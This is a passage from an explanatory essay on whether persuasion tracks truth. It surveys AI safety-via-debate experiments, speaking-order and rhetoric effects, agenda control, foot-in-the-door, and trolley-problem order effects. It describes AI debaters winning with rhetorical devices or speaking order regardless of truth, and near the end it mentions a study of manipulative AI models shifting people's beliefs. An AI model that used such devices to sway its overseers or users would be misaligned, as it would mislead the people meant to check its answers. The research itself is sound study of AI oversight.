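The false side in these debates was at a disadvantage. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to the general belief behind its specific answer, because models trained to be truthful may otherwise drift into agreeing with each other in different words. The debater with the false statement about American policy therefore also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could reply that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. In the detective story, by contrast, the friend who pointed out that Mrs Pell places orders in the family's names said nothing false. A skilled arguer who could choose which claims to make would probably avoid ones that are so easy to refute.

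The reversals in the table also differ slightly from those in the reversal test, where an argument produces the first verdict. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the first verdict came from what the person already believed, and the true and false arguments were then presented together. People may hold a verdict they have just been persuaded of more loosely than an old opinion, or more tightly because the reasons are fresh. To find out, researchers would have to show judges one side's case, ask for a verdict and then present the other side's, starting with the true case in some trials and the false case in others.

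Carro and colleagues report one finding that seems to favour falsehood, but it concerns AI judges. They gave language models a right or wrong general belief in their instructions, had them read the debates, and then let them discuss the question in panels. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that incorrect positions could be more persuasive than correct ones under such conditions. When the three judges were different models, the pattern reversed, with lone correct judges giving up their answer 19% of the time and lone incorrect judges 26%.

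Human groups showed no such tendency. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with one another, seven switched from right to wrong during the discussion and six from wrong to right. Overall, they were no more accurate after the discussion than they had been after reading the debate on their own.

### Giving one side better rhetoric

In Carro's experiments both debaters were copies of the same model, so neither had an advantage in skill. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side an advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. AI models debated four short mysteries with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Both could use any fact in the story but could not invent facts.

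In one of the mysteries, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. Fiona Duncan took it, and the clue is that her pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other suspect is Colonel Barrow, a guest in a baggy suit with pockets big enough to hide the necklace.

The researchers produced one plain debate for each story and then 64 altered versions, in which one side used a rhetorical device. There were four devices:

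- returning again and again to the facts in the opening speech, which is meant to exploit anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first
- arguing at greater length
- using legal or forensic jargon
- relying on a fallacy, such as a false choice between two options

The side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect used the devices equally often. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for getting it right.

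Judges sided 58.6% of the time with the debater who used a device. The figure would be about 50% if the devices had no effect. This 8.6-point difference is the study's main result, but it is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Only about 75 people saw each device, so none of these estimates is reliable by itself, and the study can't show whether one device works better than another.

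An effect of this size would matter to anyone relying on the verdicts, because the devices worked for whichever side had them. But the study doesn't fully test rhetoric against a competent critic. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering the plain version of the case and could not point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon, as they could in a live debate. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have come from content.

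The researchers had also selected the altered debates for their effect, keeping one only if it moved at least one of six AI models toward the side with the device and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already swayed an AI model. On the other hand, nobody tailored it to the individual judge, as a persuader in a private conversation could.

The raw choices don't quite fit the idea that the devices helped whichever side used them. In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. When that side used a device, 67% chose it. When the second side used one, 50% chose the first side. The 8.6 points are half the gap between 67% and 50%, a calculation that assumes a device helps either speaker equally. Only 72 people read plain debates, so their 71% could be due to chance. If it isn't, the devices helped only the side that spoke second.

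### Why the truth had no advantage in the mysteries

The result from the plain debates may be more important for the reversal test. Both sides had the same facts and the same model writing their speeches, and neither side used a device. Of the 72 people who read these debates, about 37 identified the culprit, which is what guessing would produce. The side arguing for the truth had no advantage, whereas judges in the story experiments had been right more than 80% of the time after a debate.

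Part of the explanation is the choice of puzzles. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used only four, and the innocent suspect in each was the one readers had found most suspicious. Accuracy ranged from 72% in a story about a missing quarterback to 29% in one about a missing briefcase, so a different four might have produced a clear advantage for truth or for falsehood. Unlike the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, these judges also couldn't ask questions or request another round.

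The rest may depend on whether the true side has decisive evidence to point to. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, such as the dents in the carpet, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Several judges chose the colonel because his pockets gave him the opportunity. One of them, in a debate where the side accusing him had the longer speeches, found that side more persuasive because it mentioned the pockets. In the quarterback story, however, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Judges also chose their own reasons, so the figures don't show that directing people to the carpet would have changed their minds.

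Still, the pattern agrees with the experiments on hidden stories, in which the debater with the true answer could often quote a line of text that the other side could not explain away. In a mystery where the evidence is who had the opportunity and who behaved oddly, both sides can explain the same facts, so an opponent gives the judge a second story but little reason to prefer the true one.

### Different lawyers, different verdicts

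Debaters in an experiment can be copies of the same model, but human advocates can't be matched that closely. Michael and colleagues discuss this problem in the adversarial system of justice, where each side's lawyer tries to win within the rules. Critics have complained that the result depends on the lawyers' skill and that American prosecutors have more money and better access to the evidence than the defence.

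A lawyer's effect on verdicts is usually hard to measure because clients and lawyers choose each other, so a lawyer with a good record may just have taken easier cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by using a rule in Philadelphia. Beginning in April 1993, the courts there sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office. For the other four, judges appointed private lawyers, whom the county paid. A defendant's place in the queue is unrelated to his guilt, so the evidence against the two groups should have been equally strong on average.

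Anderson and Heaton examined 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Some defendants changed lawyers, for example because the defenders' office had a conflict of interest, so the researchers used the original assignment to estimate the effect of having a public defender. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which had not used random assignment, they found far smaller effects.

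The defenders' advantage seems to have come more from preparation than from eloquence. Their office assigned two lawyers and investigators to every murder case, and it could hire expert witnesses without asking a judge for the money. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus extra pay for days in court. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors didn't seek it, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. An appointed lawyer who spent that long preparing a Philadelphia case would have earned less than five dollars an hour for the preparation. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that many appointed lawyers took on more cases than they could prepare properly.

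By the reversal test, the appointed lawyers were less competent critics of the prosecution's case. Murder charges that would have ended in conviction with an appointed lawyer often failed against a better-prepared defense. Some of the difference probably arose outside the courtroom, since lawyers also negotiate pleas. Both groups of defendants were found guilty of about the same number of charges overall, which suggests that some public defenders' clients were convicted of lesser crimes instead of murder.

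The Philadelphia study can't show whether the defenders' verdicts were more accurate. Random assignment made the two groups equally likely to contain guilty people, but it didn't reveal who was guilty. The public defenders could have lowered the conviction rate by preventing wrongful convictions that appointed lawyers would have allowed, by helping guilty clients avoid conviction, or both.

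## Does the side that speaks last win?

The reversal test gives the critic the last word, because nobody answers her reply before the judge gives the second verdict. If people tend to side with whoever spoke last, a critic will reverse many verdicts whether or not the first argument was sound. Psychologists call this tendency *recency*. The opposite tendency, *primacy*, is giving the most weight to whatever came first, and it would make good replies less likely to reverse verdicts that favored bad arguments.

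### Why order should not matter

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the detective story, a reader who follows it starts with some odds that Edwin stole the will rather than Mrs Pell. Each new fact multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the fact would be if Edwin were the thief, divided by how probable it would be if Mrs Pell were. After two facts with ratios r₁ and r₂,

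final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂.

Updating the odds on the evidence in either order gives the same answer. Suppose a reader thinks Edwin and Mrs Pell are equally likely to be guilty. The entry in the locksmith's order book is four times as probable if Edwin is guilty. A neighbour saw Mrs Pell leave the house that night with a long envelope, which is four times as probable if she is guilty. If the reader hears about the order book first, the probability that Edwin is guilty goes from 50% to 80% and then back to 50%. If the reader hears about the envelope first, it goes to 20% and then back to 50%.

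Some facts change how strongly others count as evidence. The order book counts for less once the reader knows that Mrs Pell places orders in the family's names, so the ratio for whichever fact comes second has to be calculated given the first. The final odds are still the same whichever fact the reader hears first, because the probability of both facts occurring together doesn't change.

If researchers give two groups the same arguments in opposite orders and the groups reach different verdicts, the evidence can't explain the difference. Judges might have forgotten earlier arguments or been swayed by a good point they had just heard. The reversal test uses only one order, so it can't show whether a reversal came from the critic's evidence or from her place in the order.

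### A model in which the last speaker wins

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the *belief-adjustment model*, which describes how people might revise their beliefs instead of following Bayes' rule. A person adjusts her current belief for each new piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on how strong the belief already is. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that a strong belief loses more from bad news and gains less from good news than a weak one, because of a contrast or surprise effect.

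Write S for the current belief, from 0 to 1, and s for the strength of an argument, also from 0 to 1. Leaving out the model's allowance for differences between people, the rules are:

- after an argument for: new belief = S + s(1 − S)
- after an argument against: new belief = S − sS

In a simple model of persuasion, an argument for a claim closes a fraction s of the distance between the judge's current belief and certainty, and an argument against it removes a fraction s of the current belief. With a starting belief of 0.5 and one argument of strength 0.6 on each side, the judge ends at 0.68 if the argument for the claim comes last and at 0.32 if the argument against it comes last. A Bayesian judge who reacted the same way to the opening argument would end at 0.5 in either order.

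| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | Bayesian judge after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The opening argument moves the belief by 30 points and the equally strong reply moves it by 48, because the reply removes 60% of a belief that the opponent has just raised to 0.80. Whoever speaks last wins, so both opening arguments would count as misleading under the reversal test.

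The size of this advantage follows from the rules. If the argument for has strength a and the argument against has strength b, then

for, then against: (1 − a)(1 − b)S + a(1 − b)

against, then for: (1 − a)(1 − b)S + a.

The difference is ab, the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. Two weak arguments of strength 0.2 give the last speaker a 4-point advantage, and two of strength 0.6 give a 36-point advantage, as in the table. If the model is right, speaking last matters most when both arguers are good, and the reversal test requires this situation because its critic must be competent.

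The critic can also win with a weaker argument. Once the opening argument has raised the judge's belief to 0.80, any reply stronger than 0.375 lowers it below 0.5 and reverses the verdict. A Bayesian judge who found each argument, heard alone, as persuasive as this judge does would still be at about 0.65 after a reply of strength 0.375, and would keep her verdict.

When both arguments are on the same side, the model predicts no order effect, because the formula gives the same result in either order. Experiments have supported much of this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training the participants did not remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors,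 who revise their view of a company's accounts with each new piece of evidence.

The rules above describe people who state their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people hear a short series of simple items and answer only once, at the end, because the opening item sets the starting point and people adjust for everything else in one go. The paper *Number averaging behavior* describes a similar pattern in research on first impressions. Primacy generally appears only when people give a single final answer, and otherwise there is either recency or no effect.

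In the reversal test, judges give a verdict before and after the critic's reply, and a recency effect is more likely in that format. Judges who heard both sides before giving a single verdict might favour the critic less, but their verdicts would not show whether the reply had changed their minds.

### Delays, closing speeches and campaigns

Studies of persuasion have never found a consistent advantage for speaking first or last. After the Second World War, Carl Hovland's group at Yale studied the order in which audiences heard opposing messages, and published a book on it in 1957. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, many studies found an advantage for the first message (primacy), some found one for the last (recency), and others found neither.

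In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that time could account for some of this. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and the defence's in another. Some people received the blocks back to back, and others received them a week apart. Miller and Campbell then asked for their opinions either immediately or a week later.

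| Time between the two sides | Time before the opinion | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | A week | The side that went first |
| A week | None | The side that went last |
| A week | A week | Neither |

The side that spoke last had an advantage when the earlier case had faded from memory and the later one was still fresh. Forgetting is fast at first, then slows, so waiting another week removed most of the difference in how well people remembered the two cases. The side that spoke first had an advantage only when people heard both sides one right after the other and answered after both had faded, which fits the idea that whatever people hear first leaves a small but lasting impression.

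By this account, the critic in a reversal test benefits most when the judge has held the opening verdict for some time and gives a final one right after hearing the reply. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections took place within one session, so forgetting probably did little to help the last speaker. It would matter more for a minister who accepts a report in spring and hears a critic of it in autumn.

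In American federal criminal trials the prosecution speaks first and last in closing arguments, while in English criminal trials the defence speaks last. In 1972, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli had students judge an assault case and found that the side presenting second had the advantage. They varied the order of the whole presentation, not just the closing speeches, so their result is better evidence for a general advantage in speaking last than for any particular rule on closing arguments. Jurors also deliberate before they vote, so they can remind each other of the earlier speech.

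In political campaigns, opposing messages can arrive weeks apart. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on how people respond to competing messages over time. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, the first experiment asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance after 9/11. Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time, but when the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had worn off.

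This kind of recency can arise without any bias toward new information, simply because the earlier message has faded. Suppose each message moves support by 10 points and two thirds of the effect disappears before the next message arrives. A message in favour followed by one against then leaves support about 7 points lower than it started, and the reverse order leaves it about 7 points higher. But Chong and Druckman also found that people who thought deliberately about the messages held more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier.

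The advantage of speaking last therefore depends on how quickly persuasion wears off, which varies a great deal. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) found that most of the persuasive effect of advertising in the 2000 American presidential election and in state and congressional races in 2006 decayed quickly, though some of it survived in the presidential campaign. In contrast, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading an opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That effect lasted at least a month, so a critic who replied a month later would still have to overcome it.

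The people in most of these experiments had no choice about what they heard. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) let people choose their own information about health care policy over time, and the results differed sharply from earlier ones because early messages dominated. People kept the opinion they had formed at the start, sought out information that suited it and rejected later arguments against it. A juror has to hear the reply, but a voter or newspaper reader can skip it, so speaking last may not help the critic with them at all.

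### Debates in which the first speaker did better

Liu and colleagues had AI models debate four mysteries and found that the side that spoke first had an advantage. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In debates where neither side used a rhetorical device, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people read those debates.

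The sides took turns through three rounds: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. The second side therefore spoke last in every debate, but about 61% of all 369 judges sided with the first.

A serious problem with reading this as primacy is that the researchers never swapped the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the stories about the missing quarterback and the diamond necklace, and always second in those about the missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. Liu and colleagues say that balancing the order across stories lets them estimate its effect without confounding. But comparing 63% with 41% also compares two different pairs of mysteries, and the second pair may have been harder.

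Judges did find those two stories harder. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% got the quarterback story right and 66% the necklace story, compared with 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The order, the puzzles or both could explain those gaps, and the human data aren't enough to tell which.

Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each plain debate. The models chose the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts on the quarterback and necklace stories, and in 8 of 12 on the other two. The second pair wasn't harder for the models, which is weak evidence against those puzzles being harder in themselves. But people and AI models may find different things difficult, and AI judges may have order effects of their own.

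An advantage for the first speaker would not be surprising in this experiment, because the design removed most of what helps a last speaker. Judges gave one verdict at the end and could go back to earlier speeches while they decided, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The rebuttals could not introduce new evidence, and the AI model writing each one replied to a fixed summary of the opponent's case instead of the actual speech. Unlike a human critic who speaks last, the model could not pick out an opponent's worst sentence or produce a fact nobody had mentioned.

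Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because an earlier experiment with AI judges had suggested that taking turns favours whoever goes second. They also swapped the order in which the speeches appeared. Writing at the same time kept the second speaker from tailoring a speech to the one just before it, so the study's low rate of right answers turned wrong doesn't measure how often a critic with the last word would succeed.

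### Why a perfect judge can still favour the last speaker

The order effects described so far come from human weaknesses such as forgetting and contrast. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) showed mathematically that the last speaker can have an advantage even when the judge follows Bayes' rule and nobody lies.

They study a simplified game called *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity f that depends on them. The two debaters know every feature. The game goes like this:

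1. Each debater names an answer, a₁ or a₂, between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns, starting with a randomly chosen debater. On each turn a debater reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet.
3. After N turns each, the judge works out the expected value of f from everything the debaters have revealed. Call it f̂.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins. The first debater's score is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second's is the same number with the opposite sign.

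The model leaves out lies because the judge can check a feature and punish a false report. The judge knows how likely each value is before the debate and updates correctly on what she hears, but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal one feature rather than another.

Once the answers are fixed, one debater wants the final belief f̂ to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. The debater who moves last can choose the best response to everything said so far, whereas the opponent had to move without knowing that response. The final belief is therefore at least as high when the debater who wants it high moves last as when she moves first. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers for both debaters are those between these two final beliefs. If the debaters give different answers a₁ and a₂ from that range, the one who argues second gains |a₁ − a₂|.

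This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the order of a fixed set of facts doesn't matter, because changing who speaks last in a debate changes which facts the judge hears.

### The lamp in the corridor

A small case, adapted from one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, shows how large the advantage can be. In the detective story, the question is whether the lamp outside the study was lit on the night of the theft. Two switches control the lamp, which is lit when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up one night in ten, independently of the other. On the night of the theft both were up, so the lamp was dark.

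The judge knows how the switches work but not how they were set. Ann argues that the lamp was lit, and Ben argues that it was dark. Each may reveal one true fact. Before they speak, the judge thinks there is an 18% chance that the lamp was lit (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If she learns that one switch was up, her estimate rises to 90%, because the lamp was lit unless the other switch was up too. If she learns that both were up, it falls to zero.

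Suppose Ben speaks last. If Ann reveals that one switch was up, Ben reveals the other switch and wins. So Ann does better to mention something irrelevant, such as the colour of the carpet. Revealing a switch would then help Ann, so Ben also mentions something irrelevant and the judge stays at 18%.

If Ann speaks last, Ben can't stop her. When he mentions the carpet, she reveals one switch and the judge goes to 90%. When he reveals a switch himself, the judge is already at 90%, and Ann mentions the carpet.

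| Who speaks last | Judge's final belief that the lamp was lit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who says it was dark | 18% | Dark (right) |
| Ann, who says it was lit | 90% | Lit (wrong) |

The judge reasons correctly and hears only true statements, yet the verdict depends entirely on the speaking order. If Ben argues first and Ann is the critic, the reversal test counts Ben's argument as misleading, although his answer is right. He needed to reveal two facts to prove it, but the rules allowed him only one. If each debater could reveal two, Ben could name both switches and bring the judge's belief to zero whoever went last. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that when each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone, the best answer is the true one.

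With more switches, all of them up, a judge who hears too few facts fares worse. Each newly revealed switch would swing her from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. Kovařík and Carey compare this to debates in which a judge always sides with whoever spoke most recently.

The advantage arises because the facts interact. What one switch shows depends on the other. Kovařík and Carey show that when arguments give independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car, the likelihood ratios multiply, each debater uses the strongest points available, and the final belief is the same in both orders. But many rebuttals do interact with the argument they answer. For example, the remark that Mrs Pell places orders in the family's names matters only because of the order book.

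Kovařík and Carey describe a related difficulty, which they call distracting evidence. A debater reveals an unlikely problem with the opponent's case, and the judge abandons the case until someone reveals an equally unlikely fact that solves the problem. For example, a debater might reveal that the locksmith once went to prison for forging entries, and the opponent might answer that the police have examined this entry and found it genuine. In a long debate, the honest debater uses up turns answering such problems. In a reversal test, the critic makes the only reply, so if the critic raises such a problem, the judge never hears the solution.

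### Swapping the order

Kovařík and Carey conclude from their result that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This is because any answer between the two final beliefs is equally good play. With the lamp, those answers run from 0.18 to 0.90, a range of 0.72, so at least one must be 0.36 or more from the truth, wherever the truth lies. Here the error can reach 0.90, because the true value is zero.

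This rule is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Researchers can run a debate in both orders before different judges and compare the verdicts. With the detective story, for example, they could let Edwin's accuser go first for half of the readers.

But the rule can only warn of a problem, and a small difference between the orders doesn't show that a debate tracks the truth. Suppose Edwin has an alibi that holds only if ten separate things are all true, and the judge gives each an independent probability of ½. All ten are true, but his defender has time to reveal only three. The judge then gives the alibi a probability of (½)⁷, or less than 1%. The opponent can win by talking about something else, whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs much more evidence than the other to make its case.

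The rule applies to speaking first as well as to speaking last. Kovařík and Carey note that in real debates the first speaker may have an advantage because of anchoring or because she gets to frame the question. If speaking order caused a gap like the one between 75% and 32% in the plain mystery debates, that would be a strong warning. To find out, Liu and colleagues would have to run each mystery twice, with the side accusing the culprit speaking first in one run and second in the other.

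## Can a chosen sequence of steps lead people to a verdict they would otherwise reject?

A persuader with no opponent also chooses which questions the judge answers and in what order. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains to Socrates that people who talk to him feel "led astray a little at each step in the argument" because they have less skill at asking and answering questions. He says the small errors add up until their old opinions seem upside down. He compares them to weak draughts players whom a better player has left with no piece to move.

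A persuader could choose steps that exploit circular preferences, people's wish to be consistent with what they have already agreed to, or the influence of one example on how they judge the next. The first is a matter of mathematics, and psychologists have run experiments on the other two.

### Choosing which comparison comes first

Suppose the detective story has a third suspect, the gardener, and three readers vote on who took the will. They rank the suspects like this:

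| Reader | Most likely thief | Second | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Edwin | Mrs Pell | Gardener |
| Second | Mrs Pell | Gardener | Edwin |
| Third | Gardener | Edwin | Mrs Pell |

Two of the three readers think Edwin is more likely to be the thief than Mrs Pell, two think Mrs Pell is more likely than the gardener, and two think the gardener is more likely than Edwin. Each reader's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is circular.

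Whoever runs the vote can put two suspects to the readers first and then put the winner up against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin or Mrs Pell | Edwin | Edwin or the gardener | Gardener |
| Mrs Pell or the gardener | Mrs Pell | Mrs Pell or Edwin | Edwin |
| The gardener or Edwin | Gardener | The gardener or Mrs Pell | Mrs Pell |

The suspect left out of the first vote is always judged the thief, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the verdict. Nobody has to lie, and no reader changes her mind. Political scientists call this power *agenda control*.

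In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that circular majorities are normal when the options vary in more than one respect, as budgets do. According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explanation of the theorem, either some option is stable, meaning that no majority would abandon it for another, or every possible option belongs to one enormous cycle. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey showed that the result needs only weak assumptions. People's preferences must change smoothly from one option to the next, and no two people may have the same preferences in any region. A series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, even to one that every voter likes less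 than some alternative.

A small example shows how this can happen. Three councillors are deciding how much to spend on a library and a park, in thousands of pounds. Ada wants 40 for the library and 100 for the park, Bruno wants 100 for each, and Clara wants 40 for the library and 160 for the park. Each votes for whichever budget is closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of the two amounts. The chair puts four new budgets to the vote, one after another.

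| Budget (library, park) | Distance from Ada's ideal | From Bruno's | From Clara's | Who prefers it to the budget before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 120 (current) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | |
| 79, 139 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Bruno and Clara |
| 2, 139 | 54.5 | 105.5 | 43.4 | Ada and Clara |
| 60, 197 | 99.0 | 104.9 | 42.1 | Bruno and Clara |
| 60, 4 | 98.1 | 104.0 | 157.3 | Ada and Bruno |

Each new budget wins by two votes to one. The council ends up with almost no money for the park, a result all three councillors like less than the budget they started with.

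The chair's power depends on voters taking each vote at face value and never proposing a return to the first budget, which would now win unanimously. Feld, Grofman and Miller also found geometrical limits in *Limits on Agenda Control*. A committee is much easier to move toward the centre of its members' wishes than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end near the middle.

McKelvey's theorems are about majorities, and most single judges are safe from this kind of manipulation. If one reader ranks the suspects consistently, her top suspect wins every comparison he is in, whatever the order. The persuader can change the result only by leaving that suspect out. A reader who gives each suspect a probability always has a consistent ranking, because the probabilities put the suspects in order.

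One judge can have circular preferences if she compares suspects two at a time on several criteria. Motive, opportunity and odd behaviour could replace the three readers in the first table. Edwin has the strongest motive, Mrs Pell had the best opportunity, and the gardener behaved most strangely. A judge who always picks the suspect who looks worse on two of the three criteria will choose as the majority does, and the persuader can lead her to any of the three suspects. The theorems don't show how often people judge this way.

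### Getting agreement to something small first

A persuader can also start with a request that hardly anyone would refuse. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*, and called it the *foot-in-the-door* technique. In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives in California and asked each to let five or six men into her home for two hours to list the household products she used. When this was the only request, 22% agreed. Among women they had asked three days earlier to answer a few questions about soap, 53% agreed.

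In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in front of their house. Only 17% agreed when nobody had asked them for anything before. About two weeks earlier, another researcher had asked some of the others to display a small sign about safe driving, and 76% of them accepted the large one. Small requests that differed from the large one in subject, in kind or in both raised agreement to just under 50%.

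Later researchers found much smaller effects. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. The researchers say nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original.

Pooled results are more favourable. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined experiments in which people did one good or bad thing and then had the chance to do another. In studies where both requests were for something helpful, such as volunteering or giving to charity, people who had first been asked for a small favour were more likely to grant a larger one. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). By a standard conversion, an effect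 of that size would raise agreement from 22% to about 39%, compared with 53% in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment.

A first step doesn't always pull people further in the same direction. People who had just done something good were slightly more likely (by 0.25 standard deviations) to do something bad when next given the chance. Ferguson and colleagues say that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

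Even where the technique works, it changes what people do but not necessarily what they believe. A woman who lets strangers look through her cupboards has not reached a verdict. By analogy, a reader who has agreed aloud that the thief must have had a key might plausibly find it harder to take this back when the friend concludes that Mrs Pell is guilty, but these experiments didn't test that.

### The order of moral dilemmas

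The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied people's verdicts on moral dilemmas shown in different orders. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that order affected the judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions under which expertise would protect people from this effect, and published the results in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

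The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They read versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. In the Switch version, a person flips a switch to send the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, she pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, and in Drop, she pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

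Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. This moved the average across the neutral point of 4, from slightly good to slightly bad. Push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and Drop went from 4.8 to 4.3. A persuader could therefore use Push to make flipping the switch look worse, but Switch would do much less to make pushing the hiker look better.

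The order also affected whether people treated the two actions as morally equal.

| Pair of dilemmas | Same rating for both when Switch came first | Same rating for both when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection or expertise reduced the effect of order. They told half of all participants to reflect, think of arguments on both sides and consider other versions of the case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion about it or were experts on it were no less affected. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both dilemmas the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. The change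 was smaller among the other philosophers (from 42% to 52%), though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

To lead someone to a general conclusion, a persuader would need these effects to carry over from the examples to a principle, and the evidence for that is weaker. After the dilemmas, participants said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, which in this experiment was the claim that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. In 2015 the difference disappeared, with figures of 59% and 62%. But only 66 philosophers in the later study were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a good test of whether the first result was a fluke.

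Order effects aren't always mistakes. Someone might notice, while thinking about Push, that one person dies in both cases, and then judge Switch more harshly for a good reason. But people who saw Switch first had also seen both cases by the end, and they were much less likely to rate the two the same. Kauppinen defends moral philosophers differently in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how a person considers the scenarios. If he is right, a short questionnaire might not reveal it.

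A persuader can also choose the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about disasters in which one option would save a fixed number of people and the other was a gamble. When the options were described in terms of how many people would die, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described in terms of how many would be saved.

### Following beliefs through a conversation

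Trolley experiments have two steps, while a conversation with an AI model can have dozens, and the usual before-and-after ratings can't show at which point a belief changed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of conversations with manipulative AI models, has the same limitation. Beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction, and a second model produced almost the same figure. Participants gave their final ratings straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

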